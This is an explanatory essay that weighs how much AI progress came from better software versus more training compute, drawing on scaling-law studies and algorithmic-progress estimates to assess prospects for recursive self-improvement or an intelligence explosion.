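# AI self-improvement through software when compute, data and scale drive progress

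## What counts as software and what counts as scale

Software self-improvement in artificial intelligence means using an AI system to revise the programs, data and training methods from which developers build that system or its successor. Most writers call it recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about what the phrase covers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only to a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Today's systems are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and they already help write the code for the next generation.

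Language models became capable largely because developers made them bigger and trained them on more text with more computing power. If bigger training runs produced most of the gains, how much can an AI improve itself by rewriting code?

The classic argument is that AI could improve itself a great deal through software. The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity would design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later described a mechanism in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008). He imagined an AI asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI itself runs on the old algorithm, it can switch to the new one and tackle the next problem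 with a better mind. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it, which turns steady growth into compound growth. He expected the process either to stall early or to run away within weeks or hours, and thought anything in between was unlikely.

The objection from scale is that a language model contains hardly any code of the sort Yudkowsky had in mind. Nobody wrote its memory algorithm. The program that defines the network is short, and the abilities sit in billions of numbers that a long and expensive training run has to set. An AI that improves the program must still pay for the run. (Good might not have been surprised: he guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".)

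### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its size, N, is the number of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, the network processes D tokens from a large general corpus. After each batch, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The loss, L, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, so a lower loss means better predictions. Context length is the number of tokens that the model can take into account at once, which determines whether it can work on a paragraph or on a whole library of code.

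Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, and is approximately 6ND for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and the training program performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. The formula leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another. The number of these per token grows with the context, so long contexts add to the scale of a run in a way that N and D don't measure.

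*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model, ties these quantities together in a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss left with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for finite data. The constants A and B set the size of the two penalties, while the exponents α and β set how quickly the penalties shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The researchers trained many models of different sizes and chose the five constants that best fit the observed losses. The smaller the exponents, the more scale it takes to reduce the penalties by a given fraction. If α is 0.3, a round figure for illustration, doubling the parameters cuts the model-size penalty by 19 percent, and halving that penalty takes about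 ten times as many parameters.

*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) also fits this formula. For each combination of N and D, the researchers try a range of training settings and use only the run with the lowest loss to fit the curve, since two runs of the same size can reach different losses. The five constants are therefore specific to a recipe: a network design, an optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters), a dataset and a set of settings. To a first approximation, scaling up means raising N and D without changing the recipe, and software progress means finding a recipe with better constants.

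Treating model size (N) and the number of training tokens (D) purely as scale is only a first approximation, because choosing them well for a given budget also takes know-how. With compute (C) fixed, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that each compute budget has a best model size. The Chinchilla researchers later recalculated that size for the budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and arrived at about 40 billion parameters, with correspondingly more text. A developer who follows that advice gets a better model from the same number of operations, which is software progress even though only N and D have changed.

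### The software an AI could change

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, lists the loops through which AI might improve AI. The list includes chip design and chip manufacture, but most of it is software: a cheaper or better pretraining process, further tuning of a model's own parameters, and changes to the scaffold, the program that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and runs it as an agent. The paper calls the time that one trip around a loop takes "generation time". For software, much of that time depends on whether anyone can test a change without training a model.

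| Software | What a change might be | Does a test need a new training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | A different network design, optimizer or learning schedule | Yes, though usually a small one first |
| Data pipeline | New filters, a new mix of sources, machine-written text | Yes, since the effect shows only in a model that has trained on the data |
| Low-level GPU code | A faster routine for the same arithmetic | No; engineers compare the outputs and time the routine |
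| Post-training recipe | New tasks or rewards for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts | Yes, but it starts from an existing pretrained model |
| Scaffold | Better tools, memory or instructions for an agent | No; the agent attempts a set of tasks with the change and without it |

Speeding up low-level code does not make a model more capable, even though its quick tests make it look like a natural place for an AI to start. A faster routine for GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run models, is close to Yudkowsky's example of self-improvement that soon stops. In his example, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) optimizes itself. It gains perhaps 50 percent in speed once and never improves again, because a faster compiler is no better at finding optimizations. Likewise, a language model running on faster GPU code has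 the same parameters and abilities as before, but its developers can run more copies of it or fit a larger training run into the same month on the same chips.

Some software improvements are counted as scale. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, regardless of the hardware or how long training takes. If an AI rewrites the GPU code so that a data center completes twice as many useful operations a day, and the developer uses the extra operations to train a bigger model, the record shows a doubling of scale and no software progress.

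Changes to the training code and the data pipeline can alter what a model can do, but they reach a frontier model only through a full training run, which takes months. Retraining would slow a feedback loop but not necessarily stop it. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 research note from Forethought, models a period in which fully automated AI research speeds itself up. The acceleration takes about three times as long as it would without retraining if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Forethought labels the note rough, and the figures come from a spreadsheet model, so they are better evidence that the delay is finite than of its length. Small test runs can also be a difficulty, because improving AI algorithms often takes computationally expensive experiments, as Eth and Davidson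 (2025) note in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

To compare better training recipes with larger training runs, researchers generally measure both in training compute. An essay in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The compute-equivalent gain of a single innovation is the factor by which it reduces that requirement.

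Suppose a laboratory's old recipe reaches a certain loss with 3 × 10^24 operations, and a new recipe reaches the same loss with 1 × 10^24. The new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. The laboratory could use it to build a model as good as the old one with a third of the compute, or give it the full 3 × 10^24 operations and get a better model, one that the old recipe would have needed 9 × 10^24 operations to produce. The effective compute of this larger run is its actual training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain, or 9 × 10^24. A second innovation worth a factor of 2 would raise it to 18 × 10^24, provided that the two innovations' gains don't overlap.

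The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much better the new model would be. If a developer splits the budget optimally between N and D, the law reduces to a function of compute alone, L = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β) and K absorbs the remaining constants. With α and β both at 0.3, γ is 0.15, and tripling effective compute lowers the reducible part of the loss, L − E, by about 15 percent. The reduction is the same whether the factor of three comes from more chips or a better recipe.

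When nobody has trained a whole family of models with and without an innovation, researchers compare a pair of models instead. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how to do this for enhancements that developers add after pretraining. The method is to find a smaller model with the enhancement that beats a larger model without it on the same benchmark. The two models should preferably share a design and training method. If the larger model took five times the training compute, the enhancement improves performance on that benchmark at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. The benefit may be smaller, or zero, on another benchmark.

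The unit works best when an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every size of run. The 9 × 10^24 in the example depends on that assumption, because the laboratory measured the gain at a lower level of performance and then relied on it at a higher one. The unit also fits distillation poorly. Training a small model on the outputs of a larger one can greatly reduce the compute needed for an existing level of ability. But according to the Epoch AI essay, a developer whose largest run so far used 10^25 operations cannot use distillation to exceed that model's abilities with another 10^25, because it has no better teacher to copy. The usual accounts also leave out the compute used to train the teacher, which makes the gain look larger than it is.

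### What a historical share leaves open

With a common unit, we can calculate how much of a past improvement came from scale and how much from software. Suppose that in one year laboratories used four times as much training compute and their recipes became three times as efficient, so effective compute grew twelvefold. These numbers are invented, though Epoch AI's essay does put software progress at several-fold a year. Measured in doublings, the sensible way to divide up a product, scale contributed 56 percent of the growth and software 44 percent.

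If the supply of chips were frozen, recipes would have to improve twelvefold a year instead of threefold to keep up the old pace, which in doublings is about 2.3 times as fast. If scale had contributed 90 percent of past progress, software would have to speed up tenfold. The historical share therefore matters to the argument about self-improvement because it determines how much software progress would have to accelerate. Whether automated researchers could achieve that depends on how strongly the pace of software progress responds to more research effort, which the share does not measure. Scale may have dominated simply because companies were buying chips faster than they could hire and train researchers.

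Good thought the response would "unquestionably" be explosive. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it need not be, if ideas become harder to find or if another input, such as compute or data, limits progress. Yudkowsky argued from biology for optimism about software. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, so the gap between people and chimpanzees cannot have required a hundredfold increase in hardware. This is weak support, because such analogies are always fraught, as he conceded, and evolution is a different process from training language models.

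The software share may also overstate what software could do alone. Some innovations save a larger proportion of compute in larger runs, so some of the apparent gain from better methods may come from scaling up old ones. The Epoch AI essay concludes that existing models of self-improvement may credit research effort with gains that depended on growing compute. Yudkowsky described a related effect in 2008, writing that an AI that suddenly acquired ten thousand times the computing power would get more out of each later improvement to its code. Without growth in compute, that extra benefit would disappear. However, the Epoch AI essay also notes that capabilities kept improving in the year before it was published, without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data was probably the main reason.

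## How past gains divide between algorithms and compute

Researchers estimate software progress indirectly. They know roughly how many operations a training run used and how well the finished model scores, and they credit software with whatever improvement is left after subtracting the estimated effect of extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues compare this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot trace to more labor or capital. Any error in the compute figures, or in the assumed effect of compute, therefore carries over into the estimate of software progress.

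Researchers commonly separate the contributions of algorithms and compute in one of two ways. One is to fix a score, find the least compute any training run had used to reach it by each date, and measure how fast that amount falls. Epoch AI's essay calls this "lines on a graph". The other is to fit a scaling law that includes the date as well as model and dataset size, so that the date term captures whatever scale does not explain. This second method can use data from many more models, but its accuracy depends on the assumed formula.

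Training compute has a steadier record than algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade. At that pace, compute grows about a millionfold in ten years, so past gains could come from added compute as well as from better software.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI counted the operations needed to train later image-recognition networks, most of them from public code, to match AlexNet. AlexNet's success at labeling photographs in 2012 set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. To match it, a network had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of images. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 could do this with 44 times less compute, since it needed 22 times fewer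 passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass.

A 44-fold gain in seven years means the required compute halved about every 16 months. Hardware improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have made the same training about 11 times cheaper. But the 44-fold figure depends on small choices in how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for the size of each adjustment to the newer networks. That change alone often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with little effect on final accuracy.

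Compute grew far more than software efficiency over the same years. The compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold, which implies a 25-fold gain from software. Compute therefore accounted for 80 percent of the doublings in effective compute. Hernandez and Brown also warned that tracking a fixed score shows only how much less compute an existing ability requires, and they thought new abilities were probably a larger part of progress than these reductions.

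### A scaling law that includes the date

The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 400 models on three standard bodies of text, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. For about 231 of the models, they had the publication date, number of parameters, number of training tokens and perplexity, all of which the analysis required. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

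They then took the Chinchilla scaling law and let the model and the dataset grow with time:

L = A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates of software progress. If g is positive, a model with N parameters performs like an older one with N·e^(gt) parameters, and h works the same way for data. The formula omits the irreducible loss, E, because the researchers could not estimate it well from these results. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g + h even when physical compute stays fixed.

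Such a law can take many forms. Its exponents might differ between benchmarks, for example, or change over time. The researchers tried about 90 versions and compared them by cross-validation, fitting each version with some models left out and checking how well it predicted those models. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to three, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten best versions gives a similar central estimate of 7.8 months, but a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

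The paper calls this algorithmic progress, but it includes all software progress in pretraining, because the formula cannot separate better learning methods from cleaner text. It also cannot isolate the effects of most individual inventions. Ho and colleagues did estimate the effect of the transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models, by adding a term for whether a model used it. They put its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That would be about a fifth of all the software gains in nine years, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

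Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better software improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. That figure comes from a curve fitted to many smaller comparisons, and nobody has observed a gain that large directly. No two models in the data have an efficiency gap of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a language model on a vast amount of compute.

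### Sharing out the credit

To find what part of the improvement came from scale, it is tempting to change one thing at a time. The trouble is that the answer depends on the order. Suppose that a developer moves from a small training run to a large one and also adopts a new recipe, with these invented perplexities:

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Small run | 100 | 80 |
| Large run | 50 | 40 |

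Perplexity falls by 60 points in total. If the developer scales up first, scale removes 50 points and the new recipe removes the other 10. If the developer adopts the recipe first, the recipe removes 20 points and scale removes 40. The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Scale gets (50 + 40)/2 = 45 points, or 75 percent of the gain, and the recipe gets (10 + 20)/2 = 15 points, or 25 percent.

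Ho and colleagues divided the gains among four factors: more parameters and more data, which count as scale, and better use of parameters and better use of data, which count as software. They calculated the perplexities from their fitted law because nobody had trained all the combinations. Scale accounts for 59 percent of the gain between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, an improved kind of recurrent network, and software accounts for 41 percent. Between an early transformer from 2018 and OpenAI's GPT-3, scale accounts for 93 percent. Across all the pairs they compared, scale's share ranges from about 60 to 95 percent.

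The later pairs favor scale mainly because companies began to spend so much more on compute. The researchers looked for a slowdown in software progress after the transformer and did not find one. If anything, the rate rose slightly. GPT-3's training run was so much larger than those of 2018 that a few years of better algorithms, even with gains of nearly threefold a year, could not match the increase in compute.

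These shares are calculated from the fitted law, so its weaknesses affect them too. New methods and larger runs tended to arrive together, so any statistical fit will struggle to separate their effects. The researchers describe the Shapley analysis as only weak support for the view that compute mattered more.

### Later estimates of the rate

Newer studies cover stronger models and replace perplexity with tests of what models can do. Most of them find faster software progress.

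In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks to score 179 models on a single capability scale. They assumed that a model's score equals k·ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is how much the score rises per unit of ln(F), and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they compared four sizes of model within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation share a recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of software progress raised scores as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

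The result depends heavily on k. Using Llama 2 alone gives a rate of fourfold a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold. The Llama 3.1 models gained less from extra compute, so the formula attributes more of the general improvement to software. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies the same logic to a different measure of ability, the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, one percent more training compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.45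 percent. Dividing 1.19 by the unrounded elasticity, 0.454, implies that effective compute grew at a rate of 2.62 a year. Fourfold yearly growth in actual compute accounts for 1.39 of that. With these round figures, the remaining 1.23 corresponds to software progress of about 3.4-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold in the paper.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher's analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of about a dozen levels on an index of ten benchmarks, he plotted the least training compute any model had needed so far to reach that level. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median trend line, and 57-fold on an average weighted by how much he trusted each line. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company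 Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of roughly 40-fold a year.

Scher calls this catch-up progress, meaning the speed at which developers can match an existing level of ability with less compute. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, and they know that the goal is reachable. Neither advantage helps a laboratory trying to surpass the best existing model, so catch-up progress is probably faster than progress at the frontier. It is also less relevant to an AI trying to improve on itself.

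| Estimate | Method | Software progress per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with a date term, pretraining only | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon, minus the effect of compute | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability score, minus the effect of compute | 6× | 1–50× (range across model families) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest model at each score | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted) | 2–200× (80%, around Scher's overall guess of 20×) |
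| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Judgment from all the evidence, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The narrow interval in the top row is out of date. Epoch AI later revised it to 1.5- to 64-fold after an update to the study's data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) calls it "nice" that three sources agree on halving times of six to eight months: the 2024 study, a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a study of falling prices. I find this agreement less reassuring than the essay suggests, if only because one of the three is a guess and another tracks the cost of running models, not training them.

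The spread between these estimates matters a good deal for predicting whether AI research could keep speeding up with no more chips or people. Tadepalli (2026) simulated this question in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the answer, more than all the other inputs combined. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 85 percent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

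### Weak points in the estimates

All of these rates rest on few observations. Each of Scher's lines runs through two to eight models, and the 2025 estimates take the value of compute from two or three model families. Epoch AI's essay gives an extreme example of how a rate based on so few models can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two points implies a fivefold gain every month, or some 240 million-fold a year.

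Companies often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. If a method looks for the model that used the least compute to reach each score, errors in these estimates don't cancel out, because an underestimate for one model can set the whole trend, while an overestimate usually just excludes the model from it. An early version of Scher's analysis produced rates of around 200-fold a year because the compute figures for a couple of small models were wrong.

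Benchmarks probably inflate the estimates too. Developers can aim their training at well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data over time, so newer models may score better without improving as much at other tasks. The index that Scher used also gives weight to tasks such as operating software tools, which hardly anyone trained models for in 2023. Epoch AI's essay treats this as a reason for only slight skepticism about fast progress, because some of the gains carry over to other work.

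Post-training is harder to correct for. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the International AI Safety Report (2026) that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. The 2024 study leaves these techniques out, so it may understate recent software progress. The later studies use scores from post-trained models, but their compute figures mostly cover only pretraining. When a company uses a lot of compute for post-training, as xAI did with Grok 4, these studies count the resulting gains as software progress. Scher believes that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of models in his data, which would make the error small up to 2025.

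A more basic objection is that the date term treats every laboratory as equally good at any given moment, although some have better recipes than others. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories also choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their recipes are. If those with the best recipes also train on the most data, the fit attributes to data some of the gains that came from the recipes. Because this overstates the effect of data, a year of better recipes appears equivalent to a smaller increase in data, and the estimate of software progress is too low. If laboratories with better recipes instead use less data because they need less, the estimate is too high.

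Whitfill measured the effect in a simulation that used the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The usual method gave an estimate of only 16.5 percent when the correlation between recipe quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

The direction of the error is uncertain. The best laboratories plausibly also have the most data and compute, in which case software has progressed faster than the estimates suggest. But Whitfill's only evidence on the error's size suggests that the estimates are too high. Experiments that hold the recipe fixed find a data exponent β of about 0.37, whereas the 2024 study found about 0.04. Because the estimated rate of progress is divided by β, a value nine times too small would make progress look nine times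 too fast. An estimated tripling every year would really be a gain of about 13 percent.

Whitfill calls this a first pass, and the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data. Still, one of its authors calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's essay. Experiments that vary compute and recipes independently would avoid the problem, but they are expensive at the scale of modern models.

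### Compute at the frontier and below it

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed the scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They split each score into the effect of training compute, progress shared by the whole field, an advantage specific to the developer, and a remainder specific to the model. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

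Compute explains most of the score of the best models. Its share is 77 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model in the earliest period, and 88 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model in the last. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two. The larger training run added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's advantage 0.3. GPT-4.5 also did worse than its compute, date and developer would predict, which subtracted 1.3.

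Among ordinary models, compute matters much less. It explains only 32 percent of the variation across all 809 models, and compute, date and developer together leave 47 percent unexplained. Within a single company, after adjusting for release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times more compute to match one at the 90th. Small models have also improved quickly. Among the main developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15 percent, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold.

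The frontier result is somewhat uncertain because it depends on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues use a figure of about 4 × 10^27 operations, while a commenter on Scher's post uses about 2 × 10^26. With the lower figure and the same estimated effect of compute, compute would account for about 1.9 of the 2.5 rise in log-odds, or three quarters. Most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would also disappear. Compute would still be the largest factor, and it remains so when the researchers exclude every model whose size comes from the same uncertain source as their GPT-4.5 figure.

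The starting point, Llama 2 70B, also exaggerates how fast the frontier moved, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, several months earlier. Compute rises about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. At fourfold a year, that increase would take six years, but the two models came out less than two years apart. The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When the researchers added ten of them, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

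In this study, shared software progress was 7.5-fold between the first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the average is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to several of the estimates in the table. Oddly, the whole gain had appeared by the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024.

### Fast software progress with a larger share for compute

Software can improve severalfold a year and still account for less than half of past gains, because compute has grown faster. Ho and colleagues estimated that software improved 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, which is about 14.4 doublings. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, or 19.9 doublings. Effective compute therefore grew 22 billion-fold, with 58 percent of the doublings from compute and 42 percent from software. In the 809-model study, shared software improved 7.5-fold, compared with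 a 5,000-fold rise in compute, so compute supplied 81 percent of their combined doublings.

By the same arithmetic, software can contribute more than compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it contributes two doublings. Software that improves 2.7-fold a year adds 1.4 doublings, so compute keeps the larger share. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, software adds 3.3 doublings, or 62 percent of the total. Across Epoch AI's full interval, from twofold to fiftyfold, the software share runs from 33 to 74 percent. *From AGI to ASI* uses a deliberately cautious figure of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, which leaves 2.5-fold for software, a share of 40 percent.

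These calculations assume that software saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) challenges that assumption. It suggests that for training runs of only 10^16 operations, a decade of progress might have cut the compute needed by a factor of as little as 20, compared with 22,000 in the 2024 estimate.

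## Innovations that pay off only at large scale

Factors of 20 and 22,000 can both be right if better algorithms save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested that idea in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They could vary the algorithm and the compute separately because they trained their own small models instead of fitting a curve to models that other people had trained.

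They mainly compare two network designs, the LSTM and the transformer. An LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. A transformer uses an operation called attention to let each token draw directly on earlier tokens, and it can process a whole training passage in parallel.

### Undoing the improvements one at a time

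Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component to measure its contribution. In each one, they replaced one component of a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters with its older equivalent, retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and trained the resulting model. Then they compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all versions achieved.

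| Modern component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, an optimizer that adapts its step to each parameter | SGD, which uses one step size for all | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding, which captures the distance between tokens | Sinusoidal encoding, which marks each token's place | 1.44 |
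| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU, a simpler function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler formula for rescaling signals | Layer normalization, the older formula | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Inverse square-root schedule | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes even doubles efficiency, although the historical record suggests a doubling about every eight months.

The changes achieved less together than their separate results predict. Multiplying the separate gains for everything except the optimizer predicts a 3.55-fold gain in efficiency. But when the researchers reverted all of those components at once to make a "retro" transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient. Compared with an LSTM, the modern transformer's combined gain was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting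 a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts weren't designed for it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

The size of this shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to many training runs. Comparing individual runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55. The 21.7 figure is also not separate evidence, because it includes the same multiplied gains.

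The researchers took rough values from other studies for changes that are hard to test in tiny models. They assumed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total of about 76. Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000, about 290 times as much.

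### A gap that widens with compute

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. For each design they fitted a curve to the best loss at each compute budget, C:

L − 1.9 = A/C^a

The 1.9 is the estimated irreducible loss. The exponent a, which sets the slope, was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The modern transformer's newer components hardly change the slope, but switching from an LSTM to either transformer makes it much steeper.

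A small difference in slope has a large effect on efficiency. Let g be the modern transformer's compute-equivalent gain, so that an LSTM needs g × C operations to match a transformer that uses C. With the fitted values of A, setting the two losses equal gives

39.7/(gC)^0.067 = 86.2/C^0.093

Solving for g gives g proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The 7.9-fold gain applies to transformers trained with roughly 10^15 operations, and at a harder loss threshold the gap was 29-fold. If the curves are extended to lower compute, they cross at around 10^13 operations, below which the LSTM would be the better choice.

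The researchers then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the budget their trend line gives for 2023. The total gain at that scale is 3,360-fold.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 operations | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

The rebalancing is the switch to the Chinchilla rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. The previous rule came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, whose lead author was Jared Kaplan. Under Kaplan's rule, a developer with ten times as much compute uses 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, the developer uses 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much text.

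Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla law to calculate the benefit of this switch, and did not train models to measure it. At around 10^19 operations, the two rules lead to almost the same loss. At 1.3 × 10^22, Kaplan's rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla law gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The benefit of the correction is 3.7-fold at that scale and, by the same formula, about 7-fold at 10^23. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that nobody fixed the mistake until 2022 partly because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and partly because finding it required many expensive runs.

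The 3,360-fold total depends on a very long extrapolation. By the 6ND formula, the largest transformer run in the experiments used about 2 × 10^17 operations, about 65,000 times fewer than the 2023 budget. The LSTM curve has to be extrapolated much further, because a gain of 3,360 means that an LSTM would need over 4 × 10^25 operations to match a transformer trained on that budget. That is hundreds of millions of times more than the largest LSTM run in the study used. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls a similar extrapolation in the paper's first version heroic, and notes that the difference in slope might change with scale.

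The LSTMs were also unusually small. The largest had 20.5 million parameters, of which 19.3 million were in its table of token representations (50,257 entries of 384 numbers each). A curve fitted to networks that consist almost entirely of such a table may not hold for LSTMs with billions of parameters.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the slopes matter by making the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25 percent smaller or larger while keeping the loss at 10^16 operations fixed. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860. It also changed as they revised the paper, and summaries of earlier versions give totals such as 6,930. In every variation they tried, the transformer and the rebalancing still supplied most of the gain. The evidence that the advantage grows with compute is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

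### Whether a better LSTM would close the gap

The slope of the LSTM curve could also reflect poor tuning. Gundlach and colleagues searched for the best learning rates separately for each design. They also tried adding a second LSTM layer and using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but both made the LSTM worse. Their transformer exponent agrees with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found in 2024, but they found very little research on LSTM scaling to compare with their LSTM curve.

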